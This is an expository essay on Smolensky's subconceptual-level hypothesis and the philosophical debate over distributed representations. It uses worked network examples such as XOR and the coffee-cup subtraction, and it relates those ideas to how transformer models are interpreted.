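# Subsymbolic computation and the level at which neural networks can be interpreted

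## How a network represents and computes, and what counts as a symbol

In subsymbolic computation, the elementary operations act on items too fine-grained to carry an ordinary meaning, such as the meaning of a word. The best-known statement of the idea is *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988). Connectionism was the study of mental abilities using artificial neural networks, and language models now use much larger networks of the same general kind. To explain such a model's output, one has to choose whether to describe it in terms of single processors, large groups of them, or the concepts people use when they talk about the task. Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about which of these levels yields real explanations.

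Philosophers call the item that carries a meaning its vehicle, as ink marks are the vehicle of a written word. When a language model completes "She ground the beans and brewed a pot of" with "coffee", and correctly answers questions about caffeine, we can ask what the vehicle of "coffee" is in the model. It may be one component or a joint state of thousands of components, or nothing in the model may correspond neatly to the concept.

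### Units, weights and learning

A network consists of units, simple processors that each hold one number, the activation. Connections join the units, and each connection has a strength, its weight. One unit influences another by its activation times the weight between them. A unit adds up the influences that reach it and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum to get its own activation. The list of activations over many units at one moment is an activation vector, or pattern of activity. Some units receive the input, others give the output, and any in between are hidden units.

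Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, described a network small enough to work through by hand. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has one hidden unit. Each input connects to both the hidden unit and the output unit, and all four of these connections have a weight of +1. The hidden unit connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The nonlinear function is a threshold. The hidden unit comes on if its sum exceeds 1.5, and the output unit if its sum exceeds 0.5.

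| Inputs | Sum at hidden unit | Hidden unit | Sum at output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Without the hidden unit, no choice of weights would work. Each input alone would have to push the output unit past its threshold, so both together would push it even further, even though it should stay off in that case. The nonlinearity is also necessary, because if every unit only passed on its sum, the hidden unit would add nothing that direct connections could not do.

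A person chose the weights in this example. To let a network learn its own, Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the threshold with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the sum minus the threshold. This function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so one can calculate how much a small change in any weight would change the output. With the weights above, the smooth version of the network gives 0.56 for the input 1, 1, where the target is 0. The learning procedure compares the output with the target, passes the error backward through the connections, and changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would affect the error. With a step size of 1, one correction moves the weight between the hidden unit and the output unit from −2 to about −2.09, and the weights into the hidden unit from 1 to about 1.07. Both changes make the hidden unit lower the output more when both inputs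 are on. The procedure repeats this over many examples. It can in principle get stuck at weights that no small change improves, but Rumelhart and colleagues found that this did not matter in a wide variety of tasks.

The training examples specify what the output units should do but, as Smolensky noted, not what values the hidden units should take. In the hand-built network, the hidden unit's role is easy to describe because it comes on when both inputs are on. In a trained network, a researcher has to work out what a hidden unit does after training, and there may be no short description of it.

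### Local and distributed representation

The simplest way to represent concepts in a network is to give each one its own unit. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts.

| Item | Local code | Distributed code |
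|---|---|---|
| coffee | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| cocoa | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| beer | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| lemonade | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

In the right-hand column, the first unit is on for coffee and cocoa, and the second is on for coffee and beer. No single unit stands for coffee, but coffee is the only drink in both sets. Hinton and colleagues described distributed codes in general as patterns that pick out an item by the intersection of the sets their active units stand for.

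The overlaps affect learning. Suppose that a further unit should come on for drinks that people carry in a thermos flask, that its incoming weights start at zero, and that training on coffee adds 0.5 to the weight from every active unit. Under the local code, coffee now sends it 0.5 and the other drinks send it nothing. Under the distributed code, coffee sends 1.0, and cocoa and beer send 0.5 each, though the network has not been trained on either. This is a sensible guess for cocoa but a mistake for beer. Later training on beer would lower the weight from the second unit, so the new unit's response would depend mostly on the first. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions and so raises their estimate that gorillas do. If gibbons and orangutans then turn out to dislike onions, the estimate for gorillas falls again. A network whose patterns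 for the apes overlap in the right way makes both adjustments automatically, whereas a local scheme needs an extra process to apply what it learns about one ape to another.

Overlap also makes some combinations ambiguous. In the distributed code, activating coffee and lemonade together turns on all four units, and so does activating cocoa and beer, so the pattern does not show which pair is present. The local code avoids this ambiguity. Hinton and colleagues discussed a version of it, the binding problem, in which two dots on a plane activate units for two horizontal and two vertical positions, and nothing records which horizontal position goes with which vertical one.

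Units with broad, overlapping responses can encode spatial features more accurately than narrowly tuned units. Suppose each unit responds to any point inside its own zone of a space, and the zones overlap. As a point moves along a line, the pattern of activity changes whenever the point crosses a zone's boundary, and it crosses more boundaries when the zones are larger. Hinton and colleagues showed that in a space of k dimensions the accuracy is proportional to n·r^(k−1), where n is the number of units and r is the radius of the zones. For a feature with six dimensions, such as the position and orientation of an edge in three-dimensional space, doubling the radius therefore makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each active unit is less specific. The advantage disappears when many features are present at once, because each zone then contains several of them.

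Whether a code is local or distributed depends on which items one asks about. The four units of the distributed code could be labelled "hot", "bitter", "sweet" and "cold", which would make the same code distributed with respect to drinks but local with respect to temperature and taste. The sets a trained network uses need not match English words. Researchers also use "distributed" in more than one sense. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* cites van Gelder's point that one common meaning is only that many units represent each item. Ordinary computers also fit that definition, since a standard text file stores the word "coffee" in 48 bits, none of which means coffee. But the file's code lacks the useful overlap between items with similar meanings. Its code for "coffee" is closer to its code for "coffer" than to its code for "cocoa".

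### Symbols, form and meaning

In the older tradition of artificial intelligence, a symbol represents "coffee". Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, defined symbols as physical patterns that can be parts of larger structures called expressions. A symbol system contains expressions and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Newell and Simon hypothesized that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action.

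A program might store the expression (CONTAINS COFFEE CAFFEINE) and a rule that adds (STIMULANT x) whenever (CONTAINS x CAFFEINE) is present. The program then adds (STIMULANT COFFEE). If the programmer had typed G0047 instead of COFFEE throughout, the program would have followed the same steps, because the rule depends only on which marks appear and where, not on what they stand for.

Syntactic properties concern form, such as which symbols occur in an expression and how they are arranged. Semantic properties concern meaning, such as what a symbol refers to or whether a sentence is true. The numerals "12" and "XII" differ in form but name the same number, while "10" names ten in decimal notation and two in binary. Block and Rey (1998), in *Mind, computational theories of*, use addition as an example of computation over meaningful symbols, since its rules apply to decimal numerals, which name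 numbers. A child who sees a 7 above a 5, writes down 2 and carries 1 is following a rule about marks. The result is correct arithmetic because someone designed the rule to respect what the marks name. The computational theory of mind extends this idea to thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, mental symbols have both syntactic and semantic properties, but reasoning responds only to the syntactic ones.

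These two aspects of the symbol came together late. According to Newell and Simon, the logicians who formalized mathematics treated proof as a game with meaningless tokens, and Turing's machines likewise operated on bare strings of zeroes and ones. List processing introduced designation to computing in 1956. In this programming technique, one list could hold the address of another and so give access to it.

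To interpret a state of a system is to say what it stands for. (Newell and Simon used "interpretation" more narrowly, for a system carrying out a process that an expression designates.) Connectionists do this whenever they label a unit. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a critique of the connectionist programme, observed that such a label expresses the content of the device's state when the unit is active. The arithmetic does not always determine the label. In the exclusive-or network, the inputs could be the positions of two switches at either end of a staircase and the output could be the lamp, in which case the table above describes ordinary household wiring. The inputs could also be two binary digits, in which case the output is the last digit of their sum and the hidden unit is the carry, since 1 + 1 is 10 in binary. Both readings fit every row. *Computation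 Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation* concludes from cases like this that the meaning of a computation generally comes from whoever interprets it, but that the meaning of a thought does not. Newell and Simon's definition of designation suggests a different view of computation, because it ties meaning to what the system can do with an object. On that definition, a network wired to real switches and a real lamp would be hard to interpret as adding binary digits.

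In the caffeine program, the item that the rule manipulates also stands for coffee. Smolensky took this double role to be the mark of the symbolic approach. In the distributed code for drinks, multiplication and addition apply to single activations, while the whole row represents "coffee". His hypothesis about the subconceptual level, the level of single units and connections, starts from this separation between what is manipulated and what represents. But Hinton and colleagues, who were also connectionists, thought it wrong to treat distributed representations as a rival to established symbolic schemes, and more fruitful to see them as one way of implementing those schemes. They added that this implementation brings powerful operations, such as automatic generalization, that the schemes themselves do not explain.

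### The transformer

Current language models are transformers, which combine these ingredients on a large scale. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the dimensions of a typical one. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088 entries in this case. Each token gets a starting vector, here of 2,880 numbers, which passes through a series of layers, 36 in the larger model. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens. Each of its 64 heads computes how much weight to give the current token and each earlier one, then combines information from their vectors using those weights. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time and consists of hidden units of the kind described above, which researchers usually call neurons in transformers. Each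 part adds its result to the token's running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "coffee" gets a high score.

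Some recent models depart from the plain sum. In its V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) widened the stream to four parallel vectors per token, which the model remixes at every layer. *Loopback Transformer (2026)* reviews both this design and attention residuals, in which each layer receives a learned weighting of the earlier outputs.

In a transformer, the vehicle of "coffee" could be a single feed-forward neuron, a pattern over many neurons, or something in the residual stream. It is unlikely to be a single one of the stream's 2,880 numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of the stream, rotate the weights that connect to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged, although every individual number would be different. A direction in the space survives this rotation because it turns along with everything else. In a feed-forward layer, the nonlinear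 function applies to each neuron separately, which gives researchers some reason to examine neurons one at a time. However, a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the layers have more to pass along than there are separate places to put it, and they may have to use superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions.

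## Smolensky's hypothesis about the subconceptual level

Smolensky held that in the neural networks of the 1980s, a pattern of activity over many units represents a concept such as "coffee". He also made the stronger claim that exact laws describe the units, while only approximate laws describe the patterns. He reached both claims by asking what kind of program could underlie skills that people use without consciously following rules.

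### From conscious rules to patterns of activity

A beginner in physics solves a problem by recalling a law, such as the conservation of energy, and working through the steps. Knowledge in this form suits a culture well because many people can access it and check each other's conclusions, and novices can apply it with little experience. Smolensky agreed with the symbolic tradition that a conventional program is a good model of this kind of thinking, since the program also carries out explicit instructions one at a time. He placed such rules at the conceptual level because they use the concepts that people consciously apply to the task.

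Experts often see an answer without working through any steps. Smolensky attributed this ability, along with perception, practised movement, fluent speech and skill at games, to an "intuitive processor". The symbolic tradition assumed that this processor runs the same sort of program as conscious thought, which is hypothesis (4) in his article. Under (4a), the processor applies language-like rules in sequence, and under (4b), the symbols in those rules refer to essentially the same concepts that people use consciously. On this view, people become experts when the rules they follow become fast and unconscious.

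Smolensky rejected (4) but did not set out to refute it. He listed reasons why connectionists had lost faith in it: programs built on it were too brittle to model real expertise, much knowledge, such as common sense, was impractical to write down as rules, and researchers had learned almost nothing from it about how the brain represents knowledge. He called the search for an alternative a hunch and expected substantial tests of it to be at least a decade away.

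Smolensky replaces (4a) with (8a), the hypothesis that the intuitive processor is a network whose state at any moment is its activation vector. The network's knowledge is in its weights. One equation determines how the activations change, given the weights, and another determines how the weights change during learning.

This leaves open what the activations mean. The simplest option is hypothesis (9), a local representation in which each unit means roughly what a word means. The weight between the units for "coffee" and "cup" would then reflect how strongly people associate the two. Smolensky thought this might be enough for simple effects, such as how quickly people name a word, but not for answering questions or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The elements of a symbolic program can have simple meanings because the program can perform almost arbitrarily complex operations on them.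 The operations in (8a) are simple, so Smolensky put the necessary complexity in the relation between units and meanings. Other connectionists kept (9) and made the operations more complex. In the networks of a group at Rochester, each unit was often like a small computer running a few lines of code.

Smolensky's own answer, (8b), was a distributed representation, in which complex patterns of activity have the meanings of conscious concepts and each unit takes part in many patterns. In (8c), he added that complete, formal and precise descriptions of the intuitive processor are generally tractable only at the subconceptual level.

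| Question | Symbolic view | Smolensky's view |
|---|---|---|
| What are the operations? | Rules applied one after another (4a) | Numerical changes in activation that depend on the weights (8a) |
| What do the basic elements mean? | About the same as conscious concepts (4b) | Something finer; a concept is a pattern over many units (8b) |
| Where is an exact and complete account available? | At the conceptual level | Only at the subconceptual level (8c) |

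With the adjectives in (8c), Smolensky left room for many useful descriptions of the processing at the conceptual level, provided that they are partial, qualitative or approximate.

### Three claims that can come apart

Smolensky's hypothesis contains three separate claims. The first is that no single unit has the meaning of a word. The second is that concepts are patterns of activity across units, and each unit is part of many patterns. The third is that no complete, formal and precise account is available at the conceptual level.

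Units could lack conceptual meaning even if (8b) were false. For example, each drink could have its own separate group of units, with one unit for coffee's heat, one for coffee's bitterness, and so on. No unit would mean "coffee", yet each would belong to only one pattern. A network might also have no states that correspond to ordinary concepts, in which case its patterns would lack conceptual meaning as well.

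Likewise, (8b) could be true and (8c) false. Smolensky pointed this out for purely linear networks, in which each unit's activation is the weighted sum of its inputs. For example, in a network of two units, the pattern (1, 1) could mean coffee and (1, −1) cocoa, so that both units take part in both patterns. At each step, a unit's new activation is 0.6 times its old activation plus 0.2 times the other unit's. Coffee then becomes (0.8, 0.8), and cocoa becomes (0.4, −0.4). Every state of this network is a sum of some amount of coffee and some amount of cocoa, and the two amounts never affect each other. We can therefore state a complete, formal and precise law about the concepts without mentioning the units: at each step, 80% of the coffee and 40% of the cocoa remain.

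If we add a nonlinear function that replaces any negative activation with zero, cocoa alone becomes (0.4, 0). This is 0.2 of the coffee pattern plus 0.2 of the cocoa pattern, even though the network started with no coffee. But if the network starts with equal amounts of both, its state goes from (2, 0) to (1.2, 0.4), and the old law still holds. So the effect on the cocoa now depends on how much coffee there is.

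More generally, let W be the matrix of weights, let P be a matrix whose columns are the concept patterns, and let c be the vector of the amounts of each concept present. If there are as many linearly independent patterns as units, the activations are Pc, and the amounts after one step are P⁻¹f(WPc), where f is the function that each unit applies to its sum. In a linear network f drops out, and the matrix P⁻¹WP updates the concept amounts just as W updates the activations. The formula is still exact in a nonlinear network, but evaluating it generally requires converting the concept amounts into activations, running the units, and converting back. Smolensky expected approximate laws about concepts to hold in most networks of interest, because f is the only nonlinear part of them.

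In a commentary printed with Smolensky's article, Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields made an objection that the formula illustrates. They argued that anyone with the equations for the units and a mapping from patterns to concepts could, given enough time, calculate how the concepts behave to any precision. They thought Smolensky had turned a limit on computing resources into a principle. He replied that they had ignored the word "tractable" in (8c). He accepted that such accounts may well exist in principle, but he was asking whether any is simple enough for building models, making predictions and giving explanations. He added that the mapping from patterns to concepts is itself imprecise.

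This reply makes (8c) a more modest claim than it first appears. The claim is about the accounts that people can use, so a better method of analysis could make it false of a network even if the network stayed the same.

### What single units mean

Smolensky thought the units in (8b) have meanings, though not the meanings words have. Some readers conclude from this difference that the units mean nothing, but an earlier paper, *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (Smolensky, 1987), describes the interpretation of single units as "considerably finer-grained" than that of conscious concepts.

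Smolensky's example in 1988 was a network by Rumelhart and McClelland that takes the sound of an English verb and produces the sound of its past tense. People describe this task using words such as "go" and "went", but the network's units stand for phonetic features of three sounds in a row, such as Smolensky's example of "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". "Go" is a large pattern over such features. A simpler unit, for "unvoiced, unvoiced, voiced", comes on for "stay" because the vocal cords are still during the *s* and the *t* and vibrate during the vowel. It would also come on for "spy" and "skate". We can say exactly what this unit means, but its meaning is subconceptual in the sense that speakers do not think about it when they say "stayed".

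The example of "stay" comes from a hostile commentary on Smolensky's article by Alan Prince and Steven Pinker, who accused him of a bait-and-switch. He had introduced subsymbols as finer than everyday concepts, but the network's units also carry information about neighbouring sounds, because the network has no other way to record the order of sounds in a word. Prince and Pinker objected that, under this scheme, "slit" and "silt" share no more features than "bird" and "clam". The network also cannot give distinct patterns to *albal* and *albalbal*, two words of the Australian language Oykangand, because a unit can register that a sequence occurs but not how many times.

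Smolensky replied that a feature can be both fine-grained and dependent on context. He agreed that good subsymbols are hard to find, and said this was why researchers were so interested in procedures that let a network learn its own. Nobody had such procedures when Rumelhart and McClelland built the model, so they borrowed features from linguistics and adapted them by hand. The defects Prince and Pinker found are real, but they are evidence against this set of features rather than against the idea that units have fine-grained meanings.

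However, a network that learns its own features may be much harder to interpret. Dan Lloyd, another commentator, distinguished networks whose units stand for features of the task from those whose units are "beneath all interpretation". Smolensky still treated the subconceptual level as interpretable, but he called interpretation at this level "a messy business". He expected the typical learned feature to be more obscure and context-dependent than the phonetic ones.

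### Explaining behaviour in different terms

The difference in meaning between units and patterns affects how we explain behaviour. In a conventional game-playing program, one part generates possible moves and another evaluates them. We can explain the program's play by describing these parts entirely in terms of the game. The parts are ultimately made of operations on lists, but the symbolic tradition treats these as implementation details. If (8b) is true, an accurate explanation of an intuitive skill has to refer to units, whose meanings differ from the concepts we use to describe the skill. Smolensky called this a semantic shift and compared it to explaining heat by the motion of molecules.

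Children's past tenses show the contrast. A child who has been saying "went" may start to say "goed", and only later go back to "went". The traditional explanation, which is entirely in terms of verbs and tenses, is that the child has learned a rule, "add *-ed*", which for a time takes precedence over the stored form. Smolensky instead explains the change in terms of connections between phonetic features. The young child knows few verbs, most of them irregular, so fairly weak connections are enough to produce "went". As the child learns more regular verbs, strong connections that produce *-ed* develop and override the old ones. With further practice, new connections develop that cancel the *-ed* when the verb is "go".

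Prince and Pinker objected that this explanation gets the facts wrong. They said that the ratio of regular to irregular verbs does not change when children start to say "goed", and that all the data fit the idea that children first memorize forms and then create a rule. Smolensky replied that research had already moved several years beyond the model, and did not defend the explanation in detail. The case therefore illustrates what a subconceptual explanation looks like, but is poor evidence for one.

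He also compared symbolic and subsymbolic models to classical and quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics is a very good approximation for billiard balls and a bad one for electrons, and quantum mechanics explains why. He wanted a subsymbolic theory to show, in the same way, where symbolic models are approximately right and why. A table in his article gives the precision he expected for three systems performing the same task: a brain, a computer running a subsymbolic network, and a conventional computer running a symbolic program.

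| Level of description | Brain | Subsymbolic network | Symbolic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual, for intuition | ? | Rough approximation | Exact |
| Conceptual, for conscious rules | ? | Good approximation | Exact |
| Subconceptual | Good approximation | Exact | – |
| Neural | Exact | – | – |

The dashes mark levels that one can ignore when predicting the system's behaviour, because a higher level already provides an exact description. That is why the symbolic tradition took little interest in how a computer carries out a program's basic operations. Predicting a subsymbolic network's behaviour exactly requires a description of its units, but not of any lower level.

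The good approximation for conscious rules depends on a proposal Smolensky made in 1987. A network could store a verbal rule, "if this condition holds, do that", as a pattern of activity. When the condition holds, part of the pattern is present, and the network's memory fills in the rest. The network then uses its language abilities to carry out the instruction. Repeated practice would gradually build direct connections from situation to action, making the rule unnecessary. In 1988 this was only a proposal, since no network could handle language well enough. Parts of the brain column were also a hope. Smolensky wrote that the match between brains and networks at the subconceptual level might turn out to be rough, and that the subsymbolic approach could still be viable if it did.

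### Why (8c) rules out "mere implementation"

Many defenders of the symbolic approach readily accepted networks as a kind of hardware. They held that a valid connectionist model merely implements a symbolic program that gives an exact and complete account of behavior at the conceptual level. This view is hypothesis (10) in Smolensky's article.

Smolensky used "implement" in the strict sense it has for conventional computers. A machine that implements a Lisp program must go through the states the program specifies, in the specified order, whatever its circuits do in detail. If a network implemented a symbolic program in this sense, the program would be a complete, formal and precise description of the network at the conceptual level. According to (8c), no tractable description of this kind exists for the intuitive processor, so Smolensky concluded that (10) and (8c) cannot both be true.

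Conventional computers routinely simulate networks, but Smolensky argued that this does not rule out networks being fundamentally new. The symbols in such a simulation stand for activations and weights rather than for coffee or the past tense, so the simulation is not the kind of program that (4b) describes. The fact that each kind of machine can simulate the other therefore does not settle which kind of theory is right.

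This argument depends entirely on (8c), as Smolensky recognized. He wrote that without it, connectionist modelling would become mere implementation, which would be a genuine defeat. Lloyd thought (8c) was a weak basis for the argument, since somebody might yet find a neat theory at the conceptual level. The word "tractable" also leaves open the possibility that a network implements a symbolic program too complicated for anyone to find or use. In that case (10) would be literally true but no help to a scientist.

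### Antony and Levine's dilemma

Louise Antony and Joseph Levine, two philosophers who commented on Smolensky's article, argued that his two main conclusions are inconsistent. He held that the symbolic and connectionist approaches conflict, and also that they differ over the level at which an exact account is possible. Antony and Levine replied that if the two theories describe different levels, they are compatible, and the connectionist theory describes how the symbolic one is implemented. They argued that the theories can conflict only if they are rival accounts at the same level.

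They supported this by asking what the change of level involves. They concluded that the important difference is in the mechanisms, since symbolic operations depend on how a representation is built up from its parts, while connectionist operations are numerical. A change to finer meanings is not enough, because symbolic theories also use elements that people are not conscious of, such as the primitive parts into which some linguists analysed verbs like "kill", or the units of sound from which phonologists build words. This difference in mechanisms makes it hard to see how a symbolic theory could be even "approximately true" of a network. The theory might be an idealization of a system with faulty hardware, or an accurate description of one subsystem, but either would require symbolic operations somewhere in the system. Without them, the theory predicts the right outputs but its explanation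 of them is "fantasy".

Antony and Levine put the same choice in terms of constituents, the meaningful parts of a representation. A network implements a symbolic process if its weights ensure that its operations respect the constituents; otherwise, any constituents we seem to find in it are accidental.

In his response, Smolensky called this style of argument the Extremist Fallacy, the assumption that connectionism must either eliminate symbolic theories or implement them. He proposed a third relation, refinement, in which the lower-level theory implies that the higher-level theory's laws hold approximately under certain conditions. Under those conditions, he argued, the higher-level theory gives genuine though approximate explanations, which may be the only ones available for most phenomena. Newtonian mechanics is a good higher-level theory in this sense. It correctly explains how planets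 and billiard balls move, even though it assumes absolute simultaneity and strict determinism, which modern physics rejects.

On finer meanings, Smolensky agreed that what the elements mean is independent of how the system processes them. He was attacking symbol manipulation over conscious concepts. Symbol manipulation over finer elements covers much of linguistics, which he had explicitly left out of the discussion. Units in a network can likewise have ordinary concepts as their meanings, as in (9), or finer meanings, as in (8). On constituents, he pointed to his discussion of how the patterns for coffee in different contexts resemble each other, and said that this resemblance has explanatory value.

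I think the reply succeeds against the dilemma as Antony and Levine stated it, because physics shows a third option. But it does not establish that networks and symbolic theories are related in this way. That would take a derivation, like those physicists have for the limits in which quantum and relativistic effects become negligible. Smolensky listed the limits he had in mind: more units or stronger connections, unlimited time to settle or learn, and less overlap between stored patterns. He had worked through only small examples, such as a network for reasoning about a simple electric circuit.

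Another commentator, Carol Cleland, doubted that the physics comparison supports giving priority to the lower level. She used the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a cubical peg slightly less than an inch wide, which passes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. This is because the peg and board are rigid and the peg fits only one of the holes. Calculating how every particle moves would not explain it better. Smolensky largely accepted the point. He clarified that the subconceptual account is complete only in the sense that it applies to every case, as quantum theory does in principle, and need not give the best explanation of every case.

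### Bechtel's question about the kind of level

The philosopher William Bechtel liked the idea of an intermediate level but asked what Smolensky meant by "level". A higher-level description may be a more abstract description of the same things, as a street map is more abstract than a satellite photograph of the same city. Or it may describe wholes whose parts belong to the lower level, as a cell is made of molecules. Bechtel suspected that descriptions of Smolensky's units are abstract descriptions of neurons, and that concepts are wholes made up of units.

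If connectionist models are simplified descriptions of networks of neurons, the distinction between the two could largely disappear as researchers add biological detail. If concepts are wholes made of units, they are real in their own right, and a theory of them is more than a temporary substitute for a more accurate one. Bechtel suggested that in that case (8c) should apply only to the symbolic theories of the time. Work on networks could lead to a better theory of concepts, for example one in which a concept is a temporary pattern that changes with learning rather than a fixed item that people store and retrieve.

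Bechtel also worried about conscious reasoning, since people manipulate symbols when they do science or follow written instructions, and something at a lower level must implement this. Smolensky replied that this didn't conflict with (8c), which is only about the intuitive processor, and that he had explained how a network could implement conscious rules.

Smolensky was noncommittal about how units relate to neurons. He had placed the subconceptual level between the neural and conceptual levels because units are closer to neurons in how they process information but closer to concepts in what they mean. Both units and neurons involve large numbers of continuously varying quantities and adjustable connections, while modellers choose the features that units represent from existing theories of the task. He thought that the gap between networks and brains might close, but he saw signs that it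 was widening, since mathematical convenience increasingly guided network design.

In his response, Smolensky described the levels in two ways. He called the conceptual and subconceptual levels semantic, meaning that they differ in what their items represent, but he also described them as levels of aggregation, like molecules and the gas they make up. The two distinctions coincide in the networks he had in mind, where single units have fine-grained meanings and large patterns have conceptual ones. But a single unit can also stand for an ordinary concept, as in (9), and a pattern over many units can represent something very fine, such as the exact position of an edge. We therefore cannot tell from the number of units in a vehicle whether its meaning is conceptual.

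## The coffee example and meanings that change with context

In the caffeine program, the symbol COFFEE is the same string of marks in every expression that contains it. A pattern of activity that represents coffee might instead differ from one occasion to the next. Smolensky thought it does, and used the example of a cup of coffee to show how. The example was part of his answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had argued that thoughts must have constituents and that connectionist networks cannot supply them. Smolensky replied that their argument works only against networks in which single units stand for whole concepts. In a distributed network, part of a pattern can be a constituent, though of an unusual kind.

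### Subtracting the cup

In a debate at the 1984 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, Zenon Pylyshyn suggested that the connectionist representation of coffee is the representation of a cup with coffee minus that of a cup without coffee. Smolensky tried this on an imaginary network whose units stand for features such as "hot liquid" and "upright container with a handle". The subtraction removes the handle, since the empty cup has one too. The remaining features describe a hot brown liquid with a flat top and curved sides, which smells burnt and touches porcelain.

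He accepted that this represents coffee in a sense, but only coffee in a cup. One could equally start with a can, a tree or a man. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, reports Smolensky's results from a later paper: burnt-smelling granules stacked in a cylinder for the can, brown beans hanging in mid-air for the tree, and a whole cup of coffee for the man.

The table describes the cup and the can using nine yes/no features. The six that apply to the cup are Smolensky's, and the other three are invented for illustration.

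| Feature | Cup with coffee | Empty cup | Remainder | Can with coffee | Empty can | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-topped brown liquid | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curved brown liquid | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
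| Brown granules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| Granules touching metal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| Metal cylinder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A common measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For yes/no features, it is the number of shared features divided by the square root of the product of the two vectors' feature counts. The remainders have five and three features and share one, the burnt odour, so their cosine is 1/√15, or about 0.26. Two copies of the symbol COFFEE would have a cosine of 1 under any encoding.

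The parts this procedure finds are only approximate. "Brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to the combination of coffee and cup, and it ends up in the coffee remainder only because we subtracted the cup. If we had looked for the cup instead, by subtracting a puddle of hot coffee on a wooden table, the remainder would include the handle, but also the contact with porcelain and the liquid's curved sides. Adding the two remainders together would count some features twice.

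The example also shows that a symbol's context is in a different place in each kind of representation. In the expression "with(cup, coffee)", the context of the coffee symbol is the other symbols around it, and the coffee symbol itself doesn't change. In the network, the context is part of the coffee pattern itself, in the units for porcelain and curved sides. Smolensky states this difference as hypothesis (23) in his article.

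### Family resemblance instead of identity

A network uses different patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a can, but it can still treat the coffee alike. Smolensky compared the similarity among the various coffee patterns to a family resemblance, and held that what they have in common produces their common effects.

For example, suppose a further unit is meant to come on for things people buy from a coffee roaster. It has a threshold of 0.8, a weight of 0.6 from "burnt odour", and weights of 0.3 from "hot liquid" and "brown granules". Coffee in the cup and coffee in the can each send it 0.9, so it comes on for both. Burnt toast sends it only 0.6, so it stays off. The unit gives the right answer even though the two coffee patterns are mostly different.

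The roaster unit's response depends on the particular features its weights pick out, not on overall similarity. Tea in a cup would have four of the five features in the cup remainder, all but the burnt odour, which gives a cosine of about 0.89. By that measure, coffee in a cup is much more like tea than like coffee in a can. The roaster unit still distinguishes coffee from tea, because its weights favour the features that matter for this purpose and its input from tea is only 0.3.

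Lormand doubted that family resemblance was enough to make the patterns all represent coffee. He argued that nothing in Smolensky's account gives the coffee patterns more in common, in ways that affect processing, than random collections of units have. To represent something as coffee, he argued, a system must at least represent the liquid, the granules and the beans as the same kind of stuff. He thought this would take a further symbol that labels them all, which would be a context-independent representation of coffee. He considered a chain of overlaps, in which the liquid resembles the granules and the granules resemble the beans, but he did not know whether a system could keep tea and cocoa beans out of the chain.

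The roaster unit answers part of this objection, since it treats two coffee patterns alike without a label. But it would not respond to beans on a tree, which do not smell burnt. If we kept adding weights until it responded to coffee in every context and to nothing else, we would have built a unit that means "coffee", as Lormand predicted. Smolensky's account therefore works best if the different consequences of being coffee depend on different shared features, so that no single unit or pattern has to cover every case.

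### Whether the features already contain the concepts

"Brown liquid touching porcelain" is itself made up of ordinary concepts, so the example seems to explain one everyday concept using several others. Smolensky partly conceded this, writing "We should really use subconceptual features", but he thought the ones he had chosen were low-level enough to make the point. They are adequate for illustrating dependence on context, but they don't support his separate claim that units have finer meanings than words do.

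Lormand drew a stronger conclusion from the labels. If one active unit means "hot liquid" and another means "burnt odour", the two together should mean "hot liquid with a burnt odour". On this reading, the cup remainder is a fixed description of a hot, brown, burnt-smelling liquid in contact with porcelain, not a representation of coffee. It is equivalent to a logical formula that joins those properties with "and", the kind of formula Fodor and Pylyshyn said a mind needs. He pointed out that the pattern for "cup with coffee" would not respond to a cup of coffee beans, and might well respond to a cup of fake coffee. A looser standard for what a pattern means would not help Smolensky, because it would also make the English phrases "hot brown liquid" and "hanging brown beans" context-dependent representations of coffee.

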